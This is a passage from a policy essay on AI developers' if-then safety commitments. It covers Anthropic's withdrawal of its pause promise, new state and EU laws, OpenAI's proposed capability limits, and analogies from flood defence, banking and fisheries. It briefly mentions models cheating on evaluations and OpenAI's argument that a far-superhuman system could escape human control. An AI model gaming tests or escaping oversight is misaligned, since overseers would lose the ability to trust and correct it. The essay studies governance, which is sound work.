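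Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He calls the policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for the broken promise. His testimony matters because he has no interest in defending the revision, but it is one person's memory of private conversations. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supports part of it. Thomas considers version 3.0 an improvement, but he admits that much of the original text, and many statements by employees including himself, made the commitments sound far more rigid than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement.

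Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that Anthropic and its staff used the promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment. He disagrees about regulation, because he thinks the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law.

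If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Anthropic received the early benefits of its promise and then withdrew it before bearing its full burden, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Nobody seems to have collected such accounts systematically, so the size of the damage is hard to judge. Karnofsky had written publicly about escape clauses since 2023 and had always presented regulation as the main purpose of the commitments. Even Habryka considers what Karnofsky told him consistent, so the complaint applies more to Anthropic's other staff than to Karnofsky.

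Under the old policy, work could stop when a model reached a trigger. Chris Painter of METR fears that without such triggers, the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's risk reports may show the increase, but someone would still have to decide when it was large enough to require action.

### Delays that Anthropic did not have to make

Although Anthropic had dropped the promise nine months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

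Some news reports combined this with another delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that Anthropic had separately delayed the general release of some finished models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

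These decisions count against the view that a company will never slow down unless forced to, but they were much smaller steps than the pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. If the length of tasks that rivals' models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks and eightfold in a year. A developer might recover from a six-week delay with one good model, but recovering from a year's delay would be much harder.

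Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic lost by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the delay was real, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. The legal duty to investors thus gave the public a better reason to believe the delay was real than a voluntary safety policy could.

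Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement. If investors reward caution, keeping a safety promise is less costly than the theory assumes. But an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Investors might also react differently to a one-year delay than to a six-week one.

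Mowshowitz had written in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period, to its own significant disadvantage, he would publicly admit that he had been wrong about it. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that standard. Mythos is a stronger candidate. Amodei says Anthropic held it back from February to June 2026, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. The company apparently accepted a substantial commercial cost during the same months it was withdrawing its promise to do so.

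### Competition or correction

Anthropic's revision may show the entrenchment problem returning through competition, or it may show a company correcting a rule it wrote before it knew enough. Collingridge would have feared the first possibility. He wanted people to find their mistakes early and correct them easily, so he would have welcomed the second.

There is good evidence that Anthropic learned from trying to follow the policy. In 2023 it did not know that its tests would be so hard to interpret, or what safeguards its later models would need. Habryka agreed that the policy was unworkable, which makes it harder to dismiss this account as an excuse.

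But Anthropic had known about competition from the start. METR described the danger of careful developers slowing down while others rushed ahead, and Anthropic's first policy had a clause for an extreme version of that situation. The company may have learned that governments would do less about the problem than it had hoped. A weaker government response would be a reason to expect less from a pause, but it is also the situation in which a promise to stop would have had to restrain the company.

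The law that Amodei now wants also suggests that Anthropic did not conclude its old rule was a mistake, since its chief executive would then have little reason to want that rule for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether but calls for the industry to slow down. Johnson reports that Amodei favours blocking the training and release of new models until developers have suitable safeguards, because this would encourage them to build safer technology. Anthropic's old policy had the same basic rule and purpose.

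On this evidence, the two explanations apply to different parts of the policy. Anthropic had good reasons to rewrite triggers it could not measure and safeguards it could not specify, but it could have done so and still kept its general promise to stop when a model was too dangerous. Competition better explains why it gave up that promise, though this does not prove that Anthropic acted selfishly. A developer that cared only about society might have made the same choice if it was sure that others would go ahead.

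Anthropic's internal records from 2025 could show whether this is right. They might show whether anyone proposed new triggers while keeping the duty to pause, why the company rejected the idea, when staff expected to need the higher safeguards, and how far behind they thought they were. Discussion of something like version 3.0 began by January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic adopted it, which suggests the change wasn't a last-minute attempt to avoid the commitment. Competitive pressure could still have played a part, because a company can foresee that a commitment will put it at a disadvantage well before that happens.

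Anthropic has promised that if competitors adopt strong safeguards, it will delay its own models until it has matched them. Keeping that promise would make its explanation about collective action more convincing, while finding new reasons to continue would make commercial interest look like the better explanation.

An earlier test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic has said it may extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. A longer delay would be harder on Anthropic than the original six weeks, because competitors would have more time to catch up and its large monthly payments to SpaceXAI would have begun. If training begins on time, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company was unwilling to wait longer.

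## Who writes the triggers and who can rewrite them

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself and needed nobody else's agreement to change it. This illustrates a wider complaint about if-then commitments, called the displacement objection.

One objection is that a trigger, which supporters describe as a decision made in advance, leaves most of the decision still to be made. Someone has to define the dangerous capability, run the test, judge whether the result counts and decide whether to amend the text. Whoever does these things can still decide when a model counts as having reached the trigger, and they decide late, when they know what they would lose by holding the model back. The commitment also replaces the question of whether to hold a model back with the more technical question of whether it has reached the trigger, so fewer people can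 help answer it.

The objection doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest, and triggers could still be useful even if the objection is correct. But Collingridge asked how a society can control its technology. If a commitment leaves the important choices to a few specialists inside a company, society may have little more control than it had without the commitment.

### The four powers

Companies define the capabilities in their own frameworks and can remove definitions as easily as they add them. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic changed its triggers for AI research in February 2026. The old policy had two triggers, and a model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 kept only the higher trigger, for a dramatic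 acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a strong safety argument at that point, but it no longer promises to make one itself.

In the same revision, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and deleted a passage placing cyber operations under active assessment. It gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Seven months later, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, so two leading companies disagreed about whether cyber capability deserved a trigger.

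Companies also run most of the tests and choose which outsiders may run others. The tester decides how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to count cheating. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it needed OpenAI's approval to publish, showed how much the method of counting cheating can matter.

Judging the result is the most private of the four powers. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve a risk report if the company is going ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. An independent reviewer must examine the report only if Anthropic judges that the model is "highly capable" and the report is significantly redacted. The reviewer then assesses whether the redacted passages change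 the report's conclusions. Staff with regular clearance can read the full reports, which gives the company a fairly large number of potential internal critics.

Anthropic revised its if-then commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Outsiders could object to each change once they had seen it, but could not vote on it.

Small choices at each stage can add up to a long delay. Suppose each of the four powers raises the capability at which the response begins by 25 percent. Each increase might be easy to defend, but together they multiply the threshold by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. If capability doubles every four months, the response starts about five months late, which uses up more than half of the eight months that a fourfold buffer provides. Strict choices would add up in the same way and start the response early, and both outcomes could occur under the same written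 trigger.

### How an early definition becomes entrenched

Collingridge worried that experts would protect a technology from criticism. Genus and Stirling explain that he called this dogmatism and expected it where nobody openly scrutinised the experts or where the people monitoring them could not form an independent view. He thought experts tended to be too optimistic and narrowly technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work.

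He identified three conditions that make biased expertise hard to detect. Some interests can pay for far more expertise than others. A few experts can dominate a field and its agenda, which is the Kehoe problem. Bureaucratic rules can impose secrecy or protect important facts from criticism.

The first two conditions explain how Robert Kehoe's mistaken limit for lead could last so long. Anyone who wanted to challenge it needed measurements, and the industry controlled the research. The limit also made some research seem unnecessary, because if harm began only at 80 micrograms, there was little reason to study children with 20. An early definition can therefore discourage people from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

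A trigger for AI could have the same effect. Once a company decides that a capability does not need a trigger, it has less reason to build tests for it, and the absence of alarming results may seem to confirm the decision. All three of Collingridge's conditions are present to some extent. Developers control access to the models, only a few organisations have the skill to test them, and companies redact what they publish.

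Definitions also spread. According to Williams and Freund, many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and legislators in California, New York and Europe based their rules on such frameworks. California enacted its law two years after Anthropic's first policy appeared.

Kehoe's limit remained influential for decades, whereas AI companies rewrite their triggers every few months and disagree about which ones to have. No single AI threshold has comparable authority. But the arrangement in which developers write their own triggers for a short list of catastrophes does seem to be getting harder to change. If that arrangement favours high triggers, replacing a badly chosen trigger will not remove the bias.

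Collingridge thought people should expect experts to disagree, and saw nothing wrong with scientists advocating particular policies. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer includes a modest application of this idea, suggesting that government AI safety institutes publish their own non-binding guidance on triggers as a check on the companies' choices. A developer could ignore the guidance, but everyone could see where the developer had set higher triggers.

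### What the laws took from the companies

The new laws use two kinds of threshold. Legislators set the one that determines which developers the law covers, but they largely left it to developers to decide when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to require a response.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds it uses. The law defines that risk as the possibility of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds.

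As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model and takes effect in January 2027. It adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply.

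| Rules | Who sets the capability threshold | Who can change it, and how quickly | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer, at any time, but it must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days | A legal duty to follow the published framework, incident reports, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, under similar publication rules | Incident reports within 72 hours, an oversight office, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
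| EU code of practice | The developer, which must justify its choice and cover four named risks | The developer, which must send the updated text to the EU's AI Office within five business days | A promise to proceed only if the developer finds the risks acceptable, with the European Commission overseeing compliance with the Act |

A company can change the threshold that governs its own response in an afternoon, but changing the legal thresholds that determine who is covered may take months. California's legislature would have to pass an amendment, though a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without new legislation, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

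Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its framework may be fined, but one that changes its framework only has to publish the new text and explain the change. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep that promise. The law makes it legally risky for a company to ignore its published rules, which voluntary commitments alone did not, but the company can still change those rules, as Anthropic did.

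The law may not apply to the text that the public knows best. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI also explains its legal compliance in a separate document. Separate documents can make sense, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas California's definition of catastrophe starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion. But a company with two documents can weaken its more ambitious promises in one without changing the legally required commitments in the other.

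The European code goes further by barring a developer from proceeding if it finds a model's risks unacceptable under the developer's own criteria. The developer still writes the criteria and makes the finding, but it must justify both to an office that can question them.

### Karnofsky's timetable

In 2024 Karnofsky gave an example of how voluntary commitments might become enforceable. He thought their success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The dates in his example were illustrative, but they can be compared with what happened.

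| Step | When Karnofsky thought it might happen | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More institutions publish voluntary commitments, and companies learn what is practical | Within one or two years, so by September 2026 at the latest | About a dozen companies had frameworks, and Anthropic had withdrawn the parts it found impractical |
| Formal industry standards and outside audits gain importance | Starting between September 2025 and September 2026 | Some outside reviews had begun, but OpenAI was still proposing shared standards |
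| Governments regulate, based on commitments that have proved practical | From about September 2026 | Europe had a code and California had a law by the end of September 2025, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable |

Regulation arrived about a year early in some places, before the standards and auditors that Karnofsky had expected to come first. Legislators therefore had no tested thresholds to copy, which may explain why they did not set any themselves and instead required companies to write them. Karnofsky had advised in 2024 that it was probably too early to prescribe specific commitments, and that governments could encourage companies to develop their own, as SB 53 largely does.

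The auditors have been slower to appear, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for not relying on them more. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create auditing organisations by promising to use them. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's.

Amodei also proposed legislation that would transfer some of the four powers. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests. The authorities could block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could require more.

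Another part of his plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. A company may accept a stricter rule if it is a law that also binds its rivals, and the difference between the two waits gives a rough idea of how much stricter.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports on a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI instead of setting triggers for it. Congress would make the main decision, but someone would still have to define superintelligence and determine whether a system had it.

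Neither approach has so far had the votes it needs. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

### Triggers that are too easy to move

Keeping a definition too long is dangerous, but so is moving a trigger whenever a model comes close to it. According to the argument for retroactive commitments, models have already passed nearly all the triggers people might have written in 2020, which suggests that developers have been moving triggers informally. Retroactive commitments would require developers to stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have put them in place.

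The argument also holds that a result just short of an old threshold, but close enough to cause a dispute, is nearly as worrying as a clear one, because the purpose is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous. This rule would make it harder to escape a trigger by disputing the last few points of a test score, but it would also lower every trigger by an unspecified amount.

The main reply is that some of those thresholds would have been mistaken. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate misleading text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. A permanent trigger at that level would have stopped nearly every useful language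 model since.

That reply justifies changing some triggers, but it doesn't show that each change was right. Suppose people wrote ten triggers in 2020, of which three were sound and seven were mistaken. If nobody can amend them, society keeps the three sound ones and suffers seven needless interruptions. Now suppose a reviewer can remove triggers and judges each kind correctly four times out of five. On average, the reviewer will remove 5.6 of the mistaken triggers and 0.6 of the sound ones, which looks like an improvement.

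The trade-off may be worse if the reviewer loses money whenever a trigger stays in place. Such a reviewer might still remove 5.6 mistaken triggers but also find reasons to drop half the sound ones, which would remove 1.5 sound triggers and half the protection. With or without this financial stake, the public would see a series of amendments with plausible reasons, most of them good.

Outsiders can look for signs of whether a company changed its commitments because it learned something or because the change was convenient. One is timing, as when Anthropic narrowed its security standard's coverage of insiders in the month it had to meet that standard. Another is whether the company replaces a trigger it removes. When Anthropic dropped its trigger for models that can copy themselves, it at least kept a checkpoint for further testing, but in 2026 it removed the trigger for models at the level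 of a junior researcher without adding another at the same level.

A company could make such changes easier to judge by announcing them well before they take effect. If a revised trigger applied only after six months, for example, the company could not easily rewrite the rule for a model awaiting release. The waiting period would also delay urgent corrections, so the company might want to exempt changes that make a trigger stricter.

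### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI suggested in November 2026 that the industry share its thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people should keep building more capable AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want to preserve both human control and individual freedom.

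Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the proposal's two principles. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Shared standards would also keep cautious companies from falling behind, the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

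OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a measure for such thresholds eight days earlier. Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it for particular tasks. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a value of L means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e⁻ᴸ.

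| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next range | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities that he can't name |

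The last row shows why this measure might help with Collingridge's information problem. Unlike a trigger for a named danger, a limit on perplexity could stop development before a dangerous ability that nobody had imagined appears. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would specify a concrete milestone for this in advance, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

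But perplexity is a poor guide to which abilities will appear, and nobody could have predicted what GPT-4 could do from its score. Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became considerably more dangerous. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either, and as models approach it, smaller improvements may bring larger gains in intelligence.

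The measure also depends on how each company divides text into tokens. If one company's tokens are 10 percent longer on average, a given text contains fewer of them, so an equally good model's loss per token will be about 10 percent higher. A value of 0.70 at one company would be 0.77 at the other, enough to hide the difference between the model that did groundbreaking mathematics and the start of the next range. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which outsiders can't use to check them.

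Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes someone at METR who doubts it is exactly the right measure for pacing development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because developers now gain so much from using compute more efficiently.

OpenAI's proposal could reduce each company's power to define its own triggers, but it doesn't yet specify who would gain that power. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but doesn't assign that judgement to anyone. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he gave no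 procedure for making that decision.

A common limit would also make companies more likely to make the same mistakes. People can now compare companies that have chosen different triggers. If every company adopted the same measure and it missed an important danger, there would be no rival framework to reveal the omission. Shared thresholds could therefore reduce the competitive pressure that makes companies break promises, but they could also make the Kehoe problem worse.

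### Contesting a trigger and contesting a technology

By Collingridge's measures, a trigger is much easier to correct than a technology. A company can rewrite a definition in a day at almost no cost, whereas Anthropic's purchase commitments alone total hundreds of billions of dollars. If the Collingridge dilemma now applies to the wording of a policy rather than to data centres, control costs much less.

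Making correction easier mainly benefits whoever is allowed to make it. Anthropic removed its trigger for AI that can do a junior researcher's work with just a few deletions. Restoring it would take only a few added sentences, but critics who want this can only try to persuade the company.

To contest a decision, outsiders have to know about it in time and have some influence over it. Definitions are the easiest for them to challenge, because companies publish them and a model may take months or years to meet them. Tests are harder to challenge without access to the model. A final judgement may be almost impossible to challenge before it takes effect. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, then began the release two days later.

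Collingridge believed that learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, with a veto for each. Company frameworks do badly by that standard because only the company has a veto. SB 53 lets California's attorney general punish companies for breaking their promises, but not stop them from making weaker ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine one that refuses. Amodei's proposal would create a stronger veto in the United States.

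Adding vetoes can also block improvements to triggers. Suppose four bodies must all approve an amendment, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of approving a sound one. Only 41 percent of sound amendments would then pass. If weakening a trigger requires four approvals, strengthening it may require them too, and the trigger then starts to become as hard to change as the technology it is supposed to govern.

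Everyone who might write or rewrite the triggers has a weakness. Developers know the most about their models but have the most to lose from stopping. Governments answer to voters, but they depend on developers for much of their information, and their priorities can change after an election. Independent experts may end up like Kehoe if there are too few of them. Companies acting together might prefer a limit that none of them expects to reach soon. Collingridge does not settle who should have these powers. Genus and Stirling criticise him for failing to say how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could influence decisions when others have much more power.

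Contesting a trigger instead of a technology also helps most before a developer orders the hardware for its next model. After that, the developer has almost as much reason to resist a lower trigger as to resist closing a data centre.

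## Triggers fixed in advance in flood defence, banking and fisheries

Few AI models have reached a trigger, so if-then commitments have only a short record. Fishery managers have tied their responses to measured triggers since the 1970s, American bank regulators since the early 1990s, and London's flood planners since 2012. Some of these rules worked and others failed badly, for reasons that are relevant to what AI companies have promised.

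### Counting back from the day a defence fails

Flood planners know that the sea will rise but not how fast, and a large barrier takes decades to build. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) propose a method for such cases. They cite Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable, so flood planning is more directly linked to his theory than if-then commitments are.

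In this method, every measure has a tipping point, the set of conditions under which it no longer meets its objectives. The date when that happens is its sell-by date. Planners estimate this date by running many scenarios, and a rough range is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Planners then map which measures could follow one another. In one illustrative map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can replace it with any of four measures. Two would meet the targets for the rest of the century in every scenario, and a third would meet them for only about five years. The fourth would last the century in every scenario but one, in which planners would have to switch again. Choosing the fourth is a reasonable risk only if the other measures will still be available.

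Haasnoot and colleagues call the information that planners track a signpost, and the value that sets off an agreed action a trigger. The action may protect the plan, correct it, take advantage of good news, or reassess the plan completely if its basic assumptions have failed. AI companies' triggers mostly lead to stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after a breach and an unexpectedly capable model, not in response to a preset trigger.

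Flood defences take time to build, so planners have to decide well before the tipping point. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames, shows how to find the decision date. Planners project when the indicator will reach its threshold, then subtract the time needed for planning and construction. If the projection is uncertain, they subtract more. If a defence will fail in 40 to 60 years and takes 30 to replace, planners using the average would decide in year 20, but cautious planners would decide in year 10. The lead-time formula for AI uses the same reasoning, but over months instead of decades.

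### London's moving deadlines

Britain built the Thames Barrier in response to a catastrophic flood in 1953; planners chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the Queen opened it in 1984 (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is an attempt to begin the next response before another disaster. According to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, the estuary's defences protect more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

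The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, tracks ten indicators, including sea level. Brand and Haigh put the limit on barrier closures at an average of 50 a year, because engineers need the rest of the time for maintenance. An earlier planning scenario had assumed 70. The main responses are to raise the river walls upstream, so that the barrier can stay open on more high tides, and eventually to upgrade or replace it.

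The agency and its partners check the indicators every five years and review the whole plan every ten. They can change the deadlines, but the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* states that the required wall heights will stay the same. The plan therefore lets the timing of a response change without changing its strength, whereas AI companies often revise both together.

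The first full review changed the plan substantially. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the planners had expected, so they kept 2070 as the date for replacing the barrier. But the barrier was closing more often, and the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that it also brought forward the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. This in effect extended the time between decision and completion from 20 years to 30.

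Even that may be too little. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because heavier use was wearing it out. They estimated that a replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*). The German development agency GIZ (2024) says a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years. The table counts back from each date.

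| When London needs the new defence | Latest decision if it takes 20 years | Latest decision if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 (official plan) | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 (officials' later date) | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 (officials' earlier date) | 2030 | 2020 |

If the most pessimistic combination is right, the decision was due six years before the newspaper's report. The limit on closures raises a similar problem. Rosanes reports that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the walls that would reduce them. Some officials also doubt that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners have to take part.

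The agency can also reduce closures by forecasting tides more accurately and by no longer closing the barrier against smaller river floods. The second change would increase the flood risk in parts of west London. An agency could therefore stay below its limit partly by protecting fewer people, although this one has announced the change and promised to work with the communities affected.

e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist, who criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the first barrier opened 31 years after the flood that prompted it. Her criticism has force, because the agency has shown that it can measure, learn and move its deadlines forward, but it has not yet had to make the expensive decision, and nobody has settled who would pay the £20 billion. Nor is there much evidence from elsewhere. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote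 an earlier finding that very little work had evaluated how planners use adaptation pathways in practice.

### Bank capital

The American rule for failing banks has been tested much more severely. A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. The government insures most deposits, so if a bank's losses exceed its capital, the deposit insurance fund pays. Regulators who hope a weak bank will recover may let it stay open while the fund's eventual bill grows.

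The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, wanted to take some of that choice away. Its *Bank Supervision* (1991) concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Banks with capital problems were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" requiring forceful action in response to specific unsafe practices.

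Congress passed a law that year requiring prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires more severe steps as a bank drops to lower categories. The table gives the main ratio used during the financial crisis. Safer assets count for less in this ratio. Banks also had to meet other ratios.

| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
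| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stronger measures, such as selling shares or merging |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Regulators can change most of the ratios by issuing new rules, but only Congress can remove the duty to act. Banks can't change any of these requirements. For fifteen years regulators rarely had to apply the law, because the economy was growing and few banks failed, with no failures at all from June 2004 to January 2007.

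More than 300 banks then failed, at a cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for lack of capital had cost the fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had not gone through the process. This comparison can't show what would have happened without the law, since the two groups may have failed for different reasons. Regulators told GAO that the process made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. But it did not prevent large losses to the fund, which was one of its main purposes.

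GAO blamed the choice of indicator. Bad loans, falling earnings and poor management usually appear before a bank's capital falls, because capital shrinks only when the bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and deposits of $94 million, leaving $6 million of capital, and its loans will eventually lose $10 million. Once it has recorded $4.1 million of those losses, its capital is $1.9 million, just under 2 percent of its remaining assets, and regulators have to close it. But the assets are really worth $90 million, so the deposit insurance fund already faces a $4 million loss.

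The actual losses were far larger. The 157 banks that failed in 2010 had assets of about $93 billion and cost the fund an estimated $24 billion, or 26 percent of those assets. Selling a failed bank's assets in a crisis lowers their price, which explains some of the loss. Still, a loss of that size is hard to reconcile with a rule that closes banks while they have capital left, unless the recorded capital was badly out of date.

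Low capital was a late sign of trouble, and better, earlier ones were available. GAO found that measures of loan quality and of how easily a bank could raise cash were important predictors of failure. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulators' watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the final days. The law required them to respond to low capital, but its separate standards for management, earnings and loan quality only allowed them to act.

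The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US central bank, judged that regulators had applied prompt corrective action appropriately, but that a framework based on capital had inherent limitations, which the sudden economic decline made worse. A legally binding rule can therefore bring little benefit, even when officials follow it, if its trigger is based on the wrong measure.

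GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers requiring early and forceful action, and the regulators generally agreed. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 thought the framework needed changes, though GAO noted that another trigger might be hard to implement. An earlier indicator will also flag more banks that would have recovered without help. One answer is to require a mild response to the early sign, such as a ban on rapid growth, and reserve closure for the late one.

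### Pollock and cod

In fisheries, a harvest control rule sets a catch limit based on the estimated size of a fish stock. When the estimate falls, so does the limit. Many rules also reduce the share of the stock that boats may take, and some stop all fishing below a certain stock size.

The pollock fishery in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, is one of the world's largest. Government scientists survey the stock every summer and estimate how many adults remain. If the spawning stock falls below a target, the permitted fishing rate falls with it. If the spawning stock drops below 20 percent of its estimated unfished size, boats may not fish for pollock at all. A regional council sets each year's limit in December, about half a year after the survey. Under federal law, the limit may not exceed the maximum that the council's scientific committee recommends.

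The rule faced a serious test after several years in which few young pollock survived. The council cut the limit from about 1.49 million tonnes in 2006 to 1 million in 2008 and 815,000 in 2009, a fall of 45 percent. Young fish then became more numerous, the stock grew, and by 2011 the limit had risen to about 1.25 million tonnes. The recovery was partly luck, since no rule can produce a good year for young fish, but the cuts left more adults alive to breed when conditions improved.

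Two other arrangements helped. A separate cap of 2 million tonnes on the total catch of pollock, cod and other groundfish had kept the pollock catch well below the scientists' maximum in the good years. A 1998 law had also closed the fishery to newcomers and let existing companies divide the catch among themselves, so a company that accepted a smaller catch in 2009 could expect to keep its share when the stock recovered.

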